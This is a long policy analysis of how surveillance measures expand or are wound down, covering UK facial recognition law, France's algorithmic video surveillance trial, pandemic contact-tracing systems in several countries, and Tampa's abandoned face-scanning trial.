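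Home secretaries and Parliament could have acted at any time since 2016. But the police relied on common law and general statutes for their use of live facial recognition. These powers had no expiry date, so Parliament didn't have to debate renewing them, and the police could continue if ministers did nothing.

### The planned law

The Home Office consulted on a legal framework for facial recognition from December 2025 to February 2026. Computer Weekly reports that, at the start, it admitted the existing "patchwork" did not give the police "the confidence to use it at a significantly greater scale". So the government wanted a law partly to expand facial recognition. It has also put £11 million into tripling the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales.

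On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The plan includes independent testing for bias and separate statutory codes of practice for the police and businesses. A new watchdog would monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026) says the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing regulators. If Parliament agrees, it would be the first body outside the police with the specific job of deciding when to try to stop police use of the technology.

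The government also wants the law to require that facial recognition be "intelligence led and proportionate", used only when officers believe wanted people could be in an area. The effect would depend heavily on how Parliament words this condition. In central London, with a long watchlist, wanted people could be almost anywhere at almost any time, so the condition would rule out very little. Requiring evidence about particular people would be far stricter, and would probably prevent many of the Met's current hotspot operations.

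William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, an existing independent regulator, welcomed the plan, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) says it leaves open how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a technology works, and whether the new body will have enough money. On 17 November, Webster was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. Liberty had asked the Met in June to pause until a law existed, but the force kept to its plan to install the West End cameras by December.

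## How France extended its Olympic video surveillance trial from 2025 to 2030

France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance for the Paris Olympics had an end date, 31 March 2025, unlike the powers that British police rely on, so continuing it required a new law. Parliament has since voted for an extension three times. The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, struck down the first extension. The other two moved the date to the end of 2027 and then to the end of 2030.

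| Law | End date of the trial | Where the software may run |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the 2024 Games, May 2023 | 31 March 2025 | Sports, leisure and cultural events at serious risk, and the transport serving them |
| Transport security law, April 2025 | 2027 (struck down) | Unchanged |
| Law on the 2030 Winter Games, adopted February 2026 | 31 December 2027 | Unchanged |
| Public order law (RIPOST), adopted July 2026 | 31 December 2030 | Also other events, and public places at permanent or exceptional risk |

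### The 2023 law and the judges' condition

Article 10 of the 2023 law let the police, the fire services and the security staff of two transport companies, SNCF and RATP, run the software on pictures from existing cameras. A government decree listed the types of event the software could look for. Prefects, who represent the state in each département, had to authorise every use and could do so for at most a month. The law banned facial recognition.

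According to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), which summarises an inquiry by two senators, some transport operators and local authorities were already using algorithmic video surveillance software before the trial, although it was uncertain whether they were allowed to. The law that set up the trial gave them a legal framework.

More than sixty deputies asked the Constitutional Council to review the law. The Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) explains why the judges let Article 10 stand. The French constitution allows Parliament to authorise experiments with a view to their "possible generalisation", as long as the law limits their purpose and duration. The judges accepted that the software does not change how cameras collect pictures. But it greatly increases how much anyone can learn from them, so the software needs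 safeguards beyond those in the law that authorises the cameras.

The judges found those safeguards in Article 10, partly because it covered only events with serious risks to people, not threats to property alone, and partly because no authorisation could exceed a month. They added the condition that a prefect must end an authorisation immediately once the grounds for it cease. This is easy to apply to a concert, because the grounds cease when the crowd goes home.

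### An extension in the wrong bill

An official committee evaluated the trial and reported in January 2025, less than three months before the end date. According to a later summary by the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on its bills, the committee found the software useful for some tasks and not for others, and thought it had not infringed civil liberties. The committee ended its report with questions about possible legal changes but did not say whether any were needed.

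Parliament attached an extension of the trial to a bill on security in public transport. The French constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link to the bill. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council found no such link and struck the extension down. It did so even though operators would have used the software in public transport, among other places, as Levain (2025) points out in *Contribution extérieure*, a submission to the Council about a different law.

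The Council ruled only on procedure, so the government was free to try again with a more suitable bill. The Council had removed an unrelated article from the 2023 Olympic law for the same reason, so Parliament knew the risk. The ruling's effect was also limited, because even a valid extension would have come four weeks late. The trial had expired on 31 March, and the transport law is dated 28 April. Parliament had little chance of passing a separate bill between the evaluation in January and the expiry in March, which may be why it used one that was already under way.

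### Ten months without legal authority

No law authorised the trial from 1 April 2025 until at least 5 February 2026, when Parliament adopted the next extension. The software was in use until shortly before this gap. La Quadrature du Net links to a Paris police order covering SNCF's use of the software around a France–Scotland rugby match and a Paris football match on 15 and 16 March 2025.

There doesn't seem to be a public record of whether the users then switched the software off. They probably did, because prefects could no longer authorise it. The data protection authority, the CNIL, had also carried out nine inspections during and after the Games, so SNCF and RATP would have taken a real risk by continuing to use it. But operators had used such software before 2023 without a clear legal basis, so the law's expiry doesn't prove that they stopped. The cameras stayed in place under their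 own permits. An inspector would have to check the software's logs to find out whether it was still used with them.

During the gap of at least ten months, France held its usual matches, concerts and festivals without legal authority to use the software. Neither the Conseil d'État's 2026 opinion nor the government's reasons for extending the trial again mention any harm from this. That is only weak evidence that events don't need the software, because serious incidents are rare with or without it.

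### A Winter Games law that expired before the Games

The government made its next attempt in the bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which France is hosting. This bill was clearly linked to the trial, which had begun with an Olympic law. The government proposed to reopen the trial until 31 December 2027, with the same scope and safeguards and another evaluation report due by 30 September 2027. The Conseil d'État approved the proposal in May 2025. It considered a simple renewal an adequate response to the trial's mixed results, and thought Parliament could decide at the end whether to drop the technology or make it permanent.

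The new end date fell more than two years before the 2030 Winter Games named in the law's title, so the police could not have used the software to protect them without a further extension from Parliament. La Quadrature du Net therefore calls the Games a pretext. A more charitable explanation is that the government wanted a second test and chose the next bill that was safe from another procedural defeat.

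### RIPOST

The government sought a further extension almost immediately. By 12 March 2026, five weeks after Parliament adopted the renewal to 2027, the CNIL had given its opinion on another bill that would extend the trial to the end of 2030. The second phase had hardly begun, so the request could not have been based on its results.

The new bill is called RIPOST, from the initials of its French title, which refers to immediate responses to threats to public order, security and tranquillity. It also covers illegal raves, dangerous motorcycling and drug use, and much of the public attention went to the penalties for raves. The Sénat, the upper house, debated the bill's article on video on 20 May.

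In June the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, deleted the article. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) called the technology "ineffective and dangerous" in *Amendement n° CL318*, a Socialist proposal that the committee adopted. But the full house can reverse its committees, and deputies restored the article by adopting *Amendement n° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), which the government tabled on 2 July. As a fallback, the Socialists tried to keep the 2027 end date, but they lost that vote too.

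Parliament adopted the law in July. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August and struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The extension is now Article 50 of the law.

The version the government restored extended the trial to events that are not sporting, recreational or cultural. The government gave an international political summit as an example. It also added buildings and public places that are "particularly exposed" to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. These places could include a tourist site. The interior minister draws up the list and had still not published it in September 2026.

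The maximum length of an authorisation now depended on the type of place. Authorisations for events could still last up to a month. Those for places at risk because of exceptional circumstances could last as long as those circumstances were expected to last, up to three months. Both were renewable. Authorisations for permanently exposed places could last as long as the permit for the cameras. La Quadrature du Net says the final law allows authorisations of three months at a time, renewable without limit while the threat persists, and warns that this could make the surveillance almost permanent. The restored version would not require these three-monthly renewals for permanently exposed places.

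This weakens the condition that the judges set in 2023. The restored text still requires prefects to suspend an authorisation as soon as its grounds cease, but if the grounds are that a railway station or a monument is permanently exposed to terrorism, they will hardly ever cease. Realistically, the authorisation will end early only if the minister takes the place off the list. The limits on events and on duration, which helped persuade the judges in 2023, no longer apply to such places.

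The Conseil d'État still approved the wider scope because it was limited to particularly serious risks. It noted that the new places could include some where people worship or demonstrate, but that the ban on facial recognition and the other safeguards remained. It agreed with the CNIL that the minister should give detailed reasons for each place that is not permanently exposed, instead of naming a general category. An opposition amendment in the Assemblée nationale would have kept the software away from political and trade union protests, but the restored text contains no such exception.

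The requirement of a serious risk may not rule out many events. La Quadrature du Net complains that prefects found such a risk at Taylor Swift concerts and at the NRJ Music Awards, a televised pop ceremony. The concerts are a poor example, since Austrian police foiled a plot against her Vienna shows in August 2024, but most big crowds could meet the same standard.

The French trial counts as expanded, because its purpose of securing events now sits beside the routine monitoring of listed places.

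### From thin results to a longer trial

The argument for the extensions comes from the two senators' inquiry in February 2025. They found the results "too limited and fragmentary" to justify either making the technology permanent or abandoning it. They concluded that Parliament should continue and improve the experiment before deciding, and should make the technology permanent only if the software is proven to work and not to harm civil liberties. They also praised the trial as a genuine experiment and not just a formality before a permanent law, something they thought was rare.

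There were good reasons to think that the first trial was too short. The software ran for 29 days during the Games, and few of the other events lasted more than two or three days. The interior ministry had decided against using drones or software that keeps learning while in use. The police and transport companies could not choose which product to test, and a ministry official had to supervise them constantly while they set it up. A new tool tested in a hurry may well perform worse than it could with more time. All the users wanted to continue, although they were not neutral.

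The senators also pointed out that the Games were a poor test because so many police were on the streets. Officers standing in a crowd can see that it is dense without software. This is a sensible reason to test the software in quieter places, but it also bears on the purpose for which Parliament had authorised it. If the software adds little at heavily policed events, that is a reason to stop using it there, yet the extensions kept such events in the trial.

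The results were clearer for some tasks than for others. The senators found the software broadly satisfactory at detecting intrusions, for example, but very unsatisfactory at detecting fires and falls. The government could have removed fires and falls from the trial in 2025 by changing its own decree. Parliament combined some fairly clear successes and failures into one unclear result by considering only whether to keep or abandon the whole set of tasks.

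It is hard to say what result would have ended the trial. Good results would have supported a permanent law, mixed results led to an extension, and bad results could have led to one too, because anyone could blame them on the rushed timetable. *Sous-amendement n° 1091* (Vicot, Allemand and colleagues, 2026), the failed attempt to keep the 2027 date, treated the same trial as a failure. It cited some of the software's mistakes, such as taking car headlights for fires, and argued that the known results should lead the government to stop. Nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as success, so neither side had to accept the other's reading.

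How Parliament responds to unclear results can matter more than the technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that each evaluation has a 20% chance of showing a clear success, a 10% chance of showing a clear failure and a 70% chance of being inconclusive. If Parliament extends the trial after every inconclusive evaluation, the trial has only about a 22% chance of ending within three evaluations. If Parliament stops the trial whenever an evaluation doesn't show a clear success, the trial has an 80% chance of ending after the first one.

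After an unclear result, it would be better to extend a trial once, and say in advance what the second test has to show, than to stop it. Stopping every time would mean abandoning some useful tools that had only had a bad test. For example, Parliament could require that at least half of all alerts be operationally relevant, and that the trial run until it has produced enough alerts to measure that share. A random sample of 100 alerts would usually give the true share to within about ten percentage points, and 400 would give it to within about five. Alerts from one camera tend to resemble each other, so a real trial would need more. This would not work for very rare events, such as someone drawing a gun, which the police would have to stage. For common alerts, though, it would make the trial long enough to judge the system.

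The renewal to 2027 came fairly close to this. It had no pass mark, but it kept the scope constant and required a new report, after which Parliament was supposed to choose. The senators' argument supports that renewal well but RIPOST much less, because Parliament replaced the second test before it could produce anything. The restored text also changed the year the evaluation report is due from 2027 to 2030. If the day and month stay the same, the next report will be due on 30 September 2030, three months before the trial ends. Parliament had about as little time in 2025, when its rushed extension failed.

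The government says it was following the senators' own advice. They had suggested longer deployments outside big events, and ministers argued that more varied and more frequent use would teach them more. But the senators had wanted clearly defined areas and strictly proportionate uses, such as detecting intrusions in the most sensitive parts of transport sites. The restored article doesn't limit the software to particular tasks in the new places.

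Widening a trial also makes it easier to extend again. The Conseil d'État expected the longer period to allow a better evaluation, but acknowledged that the wider scope would introduce "new parameters". The first phase produced no results for tourist sites or political summits. If the minister adds some of these places to the list in 2029, it could still be too early to judge the results there when the 2030 report is written.

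### Small steps

La Quadrature du Net calls this a "strategy of small steps", which it says slips the technology into daily life and prevents a real public debate. The group argues that the word "experimental" no longer means much after two extensions. The dates support that argument, since the 2023 law allowed just over 22 months of use and the extensions bring the authorised total to about six and a half years, excluding the gap.

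The small steps don't prove that ministers wanted permanent surveillance from the beginning, because they may have just asked for a little more time whenever they had the chance. Deputies voted on the extension, a committee deleted it, and the judges struck down one version, so there was some debate. But each vote was about a few more years or places, and Parliament never had to decide whether France should use the technology permanently.

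Besides the software's mistakes, the Socialist deputies cited the CNIL's view that automated analysis changes the nature of camera systems and could lead to general surveillance of public space. They also quoted Thomas Dumortier, who argued in Le Monde that people tend to trust machines too much. Since the system records every alert, operators who ignore one may later have to justify themselves, and so have a reason to accept it. If Dumortier is right, the operator who reviews each alert is a weaker safeguard than the law assumes. The logs could help test this, for example by showing how often operators dismiss alerts and whether they do so less over time.

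The bill on anti-shoplifting software stalled after the Assemblée nationale passed it in February 2026. An amendment there explicitly modelled the shop scheme on the Olympic trial. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse* (2026) gave the evaluation to the same committee. It required the evaluators to use set indicators but, like the Olympic trial, did not define what result would count as a failure.

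The shop bill also went beyond a limit that had mattered to the Constitutional Council, which noted in 2023 that the Olympic trial excluded threats to property alone. Supermarket theft is mostly a threat of that kind. Another proposal in the Assemblée nationale would have run until the end of 2031 and covered any place open to the public with a particular risk of assault or theft. None of these proposals has become law so far.

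La Quadrature du Net reports that the software is spreading widely in shops even though the Conseil d'État, which is also France's highest administrative court, and the CNIL consider it illegal. If Parliament authorises a trial in shops, it will again be legalising something already in use. Ending that trial would then mean removing software that shops had paid for.

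## Pandemic systems: what was deleted and what was put to new uses

Covid-19 gave governments around the world the same reason to start tracking contacts in 2020, and for most of them that reason ended two or three years later. This makes their systems easier to compare than those of Olympic hosts, which started with different threats and equipment. Nearly everyone agreed that the tools should be temporary. *Tracing app technology* (Afroogh, Esmalian and colleagues, 2021) reviews 97 papers on the ethics of tracing apps and lists temporary use first among the principles that the World Health Organization and others proposed. The systems differed in where they kept the data, who could read it and what had to happen before they ended.

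### How exposure notification worked

Contact tracing means finding the people who were close to an infected person so that they can isolate or get tested. Human tracers do this by interview, which is slow, and patients can't name the strangers who sat next to them on a bus. Phones can detect each other by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal. In 2020 Google and Apple adopted a method, similar to one from a group of European academics, that records these encounters without telling any authority who met whom. Suppose that Anna and Ben, who don't know each other, share a train carriage:

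1. Every day, Anna's phone generates a random number, called a key, and keeps it secret.
2. From this key the phone calculates a new code every 10 to 20 minutes and broadcasts it. Nobody can work back from a code to the key, so a stranger can't tell that two codes came from the same phone.
3. Ben's phone stores the codes it receives, with the time and the signal strength, and deletes them after about two weeks.
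4. Anna tests positive. If she agrees, her phone uploads its keys from the past two weeks to a server.
5. Ben's phone regularly downloads the keys of everyone who has reported an infection, recalculates their codes and looks for matches in its own list.
6. If it finds enough matches with a strong signal, it warns Ben. The health authority doesn't learn that he was on the train, and Ben doesn't learn who was infected.

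Police who seized the server would get about fourteen random numbers for each infected user. Ben's phone would give them a list of codes without names. But someone who had put a Bluetooth receiver and a camera at a doorway could later recognise a visitor who uploaded keys. They would need to have installed the equipment before the visit, and it would cover only that doorway.

The method did not address the limits of Bluetooth. In *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps*, Sapiezynski, Pruessing and Sekara (2020) describe an earlier test in which it was very hard to tell a distance of one metre from three, even with identical phones in an empty room. The signal also passes through walls, so an app may count neighbours as contacts.

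In a centralised design, the authority can read the contacts or at least connect the codes to names. Tracers can then phone people and look for clusters, and researchers can measure whether the app works. Britain, Norway, Australia and Singapore all began with this design and, according to Sapiezynski and colleagues, soon found that their apps did not work on iPhones. Some signalled that they might reconsider. Privacy was therefore only part of the reason the decentralised design spread.

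### Germany's two apps

The German government launched the Corona-Warn-App in June 2020 after dropping a plan for a central database, and people downloaded it about 48 million times. It stopped issuing warnings at the end of April 2023 and went into "sleep mode" that June. The app stayed on people's phones, but there was almost nothing left to delete or reuse.

Luca, a private app that 13 of the 16 German states paid for, replaced the paper lists on which restaurants had to record their guests. Guests scanned a code at the door, and the company behind the app stored their contact details and the time of their visit in encrypted form. Decrypting the data required two keys, one held by the venue and one by the local health office.

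In November 2021 a man died after falling as he left a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. The health office asked the restaurant to release its guest data as if there had been an infection, and the police contacted 21 people. The health office and the restaurant held the keys to the encrypted data, so they could release it together without any failure of the encryption. German law already prohibited using this data for anything except tracing infections, and the prosecutors later admitted that they had no legal basis.

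The Mainz police would have gained nothing from the Corona-Warn-App, because no authority had its users' names. From April 2021 that app also let people check in at venues without giving their names, so warning guests did not require Luca's list of them. The states let their Luca contracts expire in 2022, and the company turned Luca into a restaurant payment app.

### Singapore's TraceTogether

Singapore launched its contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Users' phones or small tokens exchanged Bluetooth codes and stored records of their encounters for 25 days before deleting them. But the government also kept a register that, according to OpenGov Asia, linked each user's random ID to a phone number and identity details, so officials could turn the codes into names once they had someone's encounter records.

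In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's TraceTogether program, said that its data would be used only for contact tracing. This was wrong, because the country's Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets the police order anyone to hand over data for a criminal investigation, and TraceTogether was not exempt. Balakrishnan admitted the mistake to parliament in January 2021, saying, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan, 2021). Fortune (2021) reported that the police had already used the data in a murder investigation.

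Minister Balakrishnan found out in late October 2020, after a member of the public asked about murder cases, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2021). The public learned of it more than two months later, in January, after an MP submitted a question. In the meantime, the government made a 70% sign-up rate a condition for easing restrictions. Participation rose from about 50% to 70% within roughly two weeks in December, according to a speech by the leader of the opposition (Singh, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*).

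Singh said that some Singaporeans suspected the government of withholding the news until it reached its target. The dates are consistent with this. When Singh asked in parliament when the minister had found out, Balakrishnan gave the October date and described several rounds of discussion with cabinet colleagues about whether to exempt the data. Whatever the motive, many people signed up relying on a promise that the minister already knew was false.

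Parliament debated a new law within a month. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, lists seven categories of serious crime for which the police could use the data, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused it faced up to two years in prison. The law formally permitted what the government had promised not to do, but it also narrowed police access, which had covered any crime. Singh's party voted for it because of that limit, although Singh himself preferred to restrict the data to contact tracing and doubted that the police needed it, since they had cameras and could examine phones. The police made no use of the data between February and August 2021, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021), so the government had damaged public trust for a power it seems to have needed very rarely.

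It is hard to say how much the disclosure hurt contact tracing. Mothership reports that 350 people asked the government to delete their data in the following month, while 390,000 joined. But people could join without taking part in the tracing, and Singh mentioned users who opened the app to enter a building and then switched off Bluetooth.

The law set no expiry date. It required a minister to name a day after which the country no longer needed the system. Officials then had to stop collecting data and delete what they had. By February 2023 the health ministry had deleted all identifiable contact data (Mothership, 2023), but the government kept registration details in case a new variant appeared. The minister chose 5 January 2024 as the day the law required. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) states that officials had deleted the remaining data, removed the apps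 from the official stores and dismantled the servers by 1 February. The police will keep the data from the murder case indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

TraceTogether therefore counts as removed, with one exception. The evidence comes from the government, and Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) praised the deletion but suggested an audit to confirm it. Still, dismantling the servers goes well beyond switching them off.

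The deletion also removed most of the evidence of whether TraceTogether had worked. In May 2026 an MP asked how many infections officials had found only because of the app. Singapore's Ministry of Health replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that detailed records no longer exist. It gave a total cost of about S$180 million and an estimate of 600,000 quarantine orders, but not the share that depended on TraceTogether. The 2021 law allowed officials to keep anonymous data for research, so they could have calculated the figures before deleting the names.

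### Israel's phone tracking

Israel traced COVID-19 contacts with a classified database that the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, already had. The database, known as "the Tool", collects the location of every phone in the country and details of every call and text message. Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works* explains that the health ministry sent the Shin Bet the names and phone numbers of infected people. The Shin Bet then looked for everyone who had been within two metres of them for at least 15 minutes in the previous two weeks, which did not require anyone to install anything or give consent.

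Israel's state comptroller later found that the Shin Bet had begun tracing contacts around 8 March 2020 without any legal basis. The government issued emergency regulations a week later and then replaced them with a decision under the law on the Shin Bet (Cahane, 2021, *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*). On 26 April the Supreme Court accepted that decision because of the urgency at the time (*Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, 2020). But it also held that urgency weakens as a justification over time, so the government would need a temporary law from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to continue the tracing.

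In July 2020 the Knesset passed a law that let the government authorise the tracking for up to 21 days at a time if there was no suitable alternative. The law was due to expire in January 2021. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) describes how weak these safeguards were in practice. The government renewed the authorisation more or less automatically and put little effort into a civilian alternative, partly because it already had the Tool. The law also did not expire in January as planned, because the Knesset had dissolved in December after failing to pass a budget, and Israeli law automatically extends laws that would expire around an election.

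In March 2021 the Supreme Court intervened again, limiting the tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with investigators. Several judges mentioned its inaccuracy. About 40% of the isolation messages that were examined proved unjustified, for example because the Tool had confused people on different floors of a building. If officials mostly examined messages that people had contested, the overall error rate would be lower. Surveillance alone accounted for only 7% of the cases Israel had detected by December 2020, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021), though officials argued that it had saved many lives.

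The law expired in July 2021, but the government revived the tracking that November for the Omicron variant, using emergency regulations that lasted five days. The government needed another law to continue the tracking. Israel Hayom's *Controversial Omicron phone tracking halted following public outcry* (2021) reports that the prime minister's office let the regulations expire after days of criticism. Cahane thinks members of the Knesset from both sides had made clear that a bill would fail. In France, by contrast, the government repeatedly found a majority for extending its camera trial.

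The permission to use the Tool for Covid ended, but the database still exists. The law required the Shin Bet to keep its contact-tracing data separate and delete it after a certain period, but critics told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Arab News, that nobody properly supervised this. Cahane notes that the government still included the Tool in a pandemic exercise after the law ended, a few weeks before Omicron appeared.

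In May 2021, during clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the Shin Bet used phone tracking to identify and text hundreds of people, telling them "we will hold you accountable" for violence. Many said that they only lived or worked nearby. The tracking system, known as the Tool, was almost two decades old, and the Shin Bet said that this use was within its ordinary powers. The Tool had been extended from counter-terrorism to public health during the pandemic, and the public health use has stopped. Associated Press' *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand surveillance* presents the texts as a case of the authorities turning a pandemic tool to other purposes, but they are better evidence of how easily location data can implicate the wrong people.

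### China's health codes

From February 2020, Chinese cities and provinces gave residents a health code, a QR code on their phone that turned green, yellow or red according to their risk of infection. People had to show a green code to enter shops, stations and offices. Local governments ran the codes and could restrict people's movements directly by changing the colours, whereas TraceTogether only recorded whom people had met.

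Officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, misused the codes in June 2022. Several rural banks had frozen customers' savings that April, and depositors were planning to travel to the city to protest. The city's own discipline inspectors found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 871 were not in Zhengzhou and had only scanned a picture of one of the city's codes. Five officials were punished. Chinese officials rarely admit misconduct so quickly. They may have done so this time because the depositors came from all over the country and could compare their codes online. The Associated Press also found that Chinese authorities had used pandemic technology to stop activists from travelling, so Zhengzhou was probably not the only case.

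China also had a national travel code, which used phone location data to show where people had been. The authorities shut it down on 13 December 2022, within a week of abandoning most of their strict Covid rules, and the phone companies promised to delete its data. Like the requirement to use the My2022 app at the Winter Olympics, it ended with the restrictions it served. Some local codes survived because they had other uses. Shanghai's, for example, now works as a general pass for public transport, hospitals and libraries. That counts as an expansion, although many residents probably find it convenient. Given what happened in Zhengzhou, the important safeguard would be a rule on who can block a code and how its owner can appeal.

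### England's Covid data store and its successor

In March 2020 NHS England, which runs England's health service, set up a data store to combine information on infections, hospital beds and equipment. Palantir, an American data company known for its work with intelligence agencies, provided software for £1. Officials said they would close the store once the outbreak was under control. That December, Palantir received a two-year contract worth £23 million.

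*Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) describes how Foxglove, a campaign group, challenged the deals in court. The government gave way in 2021 and agreed to consult the public before using Palantir's software for purposes beyond Covid. In November 2023 NHS England chose a consortium led by Palantir to build a permanent successor, the Federated Data Platform, for up to £330 million over seven years. That is up to about £47 million a year, four times the yearly cost of the £23 million contract, though the new platform does more and serves many more organisations.

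There is a good case for such a platform. A hospital scheduling an operation may have to look in several computer systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatre is free. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that the platform connects these systems without copying everything into one central database. Each hospital trust controls its own version, and names and NHS numbers are removed before data goes to NHS England for national planning. The government expects shorter waiting lists and better use of beds. If connecting data in an emergency data store proves helpful to hospitals, closing the store just to keep a promise would be wasteful. NHS England also announced the new purpose and held a tender, unlike the health office in Mainz, which invented an infection.

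The benefits are still disputed. Hegarty cites Foxglove's finding that a third of trusts using the platform's tools carry out fewer operations than before, which implies that two thirds do not. It is hard to judge the tools' effect from either figure without a comparison with similar trusts that don't use them. An independent review led by Imperial College London will deliver its final report in 2029.

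People also disagree about whether Palantir won the contract through open competition or because it already worked for NHS England. NHS England and Palantir point to the competitive tender, while critics question its fairness. Both explanations could be true. By 2023 Palantir had worked on the data store for more than three years, and that June, five months before the result, NHS England paid it about £25 million more to move existing work to the new platform. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival would have been £15 million cheaper but switching suppliers would have cost £20 million. Even a fair tender would then have favoured Palantir by £5 million, and the £1 deal in 2020 would have decided the outcome. Checking whether this happened would require seeing how NHS England scored the bids, especially on experience and switching costs.

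The first three years of Palantir's NHS contract end in March 2027, and the government had to decide by December 2026 whether to continue it. Two parliamentary committees recommended against continuing. Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* reports that one of them wanted an alternative in place by spring. On 16 November, the health minister James Frith instead announced a two-year extension to March 2029, which he called "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*).

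Ministers had reportedly concluded that replacing Palantir within four months was impractical. This is probably true, but Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, points out that they didn't have to, because Palantir must help keep the service running for up to 24 months if the NHS ends the contract. Counting from March 2027, that support could last until March 2029, as long as the extension. Ministers could have ended the contract and had the same two years to find a successor, although a departing supplier might do little to improve the platform. The extension leaves more room for delay, because the original contract allows up to seven years in total, which would take it to 2031.

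The timetable makes a delay quite likely. Frith said the new tender would start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. If it starts in July 2027, it will finish around January 2029, leaving two months to move the whole platform to a new supplier. If it starts in October, it will finish after the extension runs out. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid.

Keeping the supplier also reduces public trust. In September Frith linked mistrust of Palantir to about 60,000 more patients opting out of data sharing in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). That is only about one in a thousand people in England, but a planning system becomes less accurate if the patients who opt out differ from the rest.

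### Architecture, statute, court order or disuse

| System | Who could read the data | What ended its pandemic use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona-Warn-App | Nobody but the user | Disuse | Lapsed, with almost nothing to delete |
| Luca | Venue and health office together | Contracts ran out | App reused for restaurant payments |
| TraceTogether | Government, once it had a user's records | A minister's decision under a statute | Removed, except for one murder case |
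| Israel's phone tracking | Shin Bet | Court rulings, expiry and lack of votes | Power lapsed, database retained |
| China's travel code | Phone companies | End of most Covid restrictions | Shut down, deletion promised |
| Shanghai's health code | City government | End of most Covid restrictions | Expanded |
| England's Covid data store | NHS England and its supplier | New platform replaced it | Expanded |

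All of these systems fell into disuse for their original purpose. By 2023 the virus was so widespread that contact tracing had little point, so laws and courts don't explain every shutdown. But disuse led to a shutdown only when a system had no other use. Shanghai's code and England's data store had other uses, and both grew.

TraceTogether is the best evidence that a statute can lead to deletion, because the police had shown they could use the data and the government deleted it anyway. But the minister could choose the date, and officials kept the registration details for another year as a precaution. A statute is less reliable at preventing misuse while the data exists, as the Luca case shows.

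Israel's Supreme Court constrained the Shin Bet's tracking mainly by insisting in 2020 that long-term use needed a law. The government therefore needed a majority when it wanted to continue in December 2021, and it couldn't find one. The court did not order the Shin Bet to delete the Tool, and it even allowed the five-day revival.

Decentralised architecture gave the strongest protection because it did not depend on anyone keeping a promise. But it only suits tasks that officials can leave to people's phones. A hospital, for example, can't schedule an operation without knowing who the patient is. For systems that must identify people, the buyer has to arrange an exit in the contract, before the supplier becomes hard to replace. England arranged for 24 months of exit help from Palantir, but ministers chose the extension instead.

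## Cases where systems were taken down

Most pandemic systems were taken down because the pandemic ended. Crime and large crowds do not end the way a pandemic does, so there usually has to be another reason to remove a police system. Some have been removed, for example because the product was useless or a promise had been broken, but the authorities have often left the cameras up.

### Tampa: face scanning that found nobody

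On 28 January 2001, facial recognition software compared the faces of fans arriving at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, with pictures of wanted people. Nobody had told the fans. Vice's *That Time the Super Bowl Secretly Used Facial Recognition Software on Fans* reports that police later said the software had helped them identify 19 people with outstanding warrants. IAPP's *This week in privacy history* (2010) calls the experiment a failure that identified no criminals. Both accounts could be right if the 19 were matches that no officer confirmed.

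The city then accepted a free one-year trial of face recognition software. Police began scanning people in Ybor City, a nightlife district, on 29 June 2001, according to *Drawing a Blank*, a report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The system covered 16 blocks. A local ACLU official quoted in Nextgov's *Tampa drops face software* (2003) complained that the city had held no public hearing first.

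After nearly a year, Tampa's face-recognition software had raised many false alerts and had not correctly identified anyone. Security Sales & Integration's *Ybor City Surveillance Cameras Yielding No Arrests* (2002) reports that the police still planned to recommend it to the city council. They did not use it for a time, which they blamed on a reorganisation of police districts. ACLU's *Poor Performance of Tampa's Face-Recognition Technology* reasonably argues that officers were unlikely to leave a valuable tool idle for so long because of a reorganisation.

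Tampa's police department dropped its facial-recognition system in August 2003, after "two years, zero arrests and zero positive identifications", as Krause wrote in *Fla. Police Eliminate Controversial Facial-Recognition System*. The police chief said the force had decided not to renew its annual agreement with the software's maker, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Tampa Police Nix Facial Recognition*. Civil liberties objections apparently had little to do with the decision. A police spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that "it didn't work", according to the paper's *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*.

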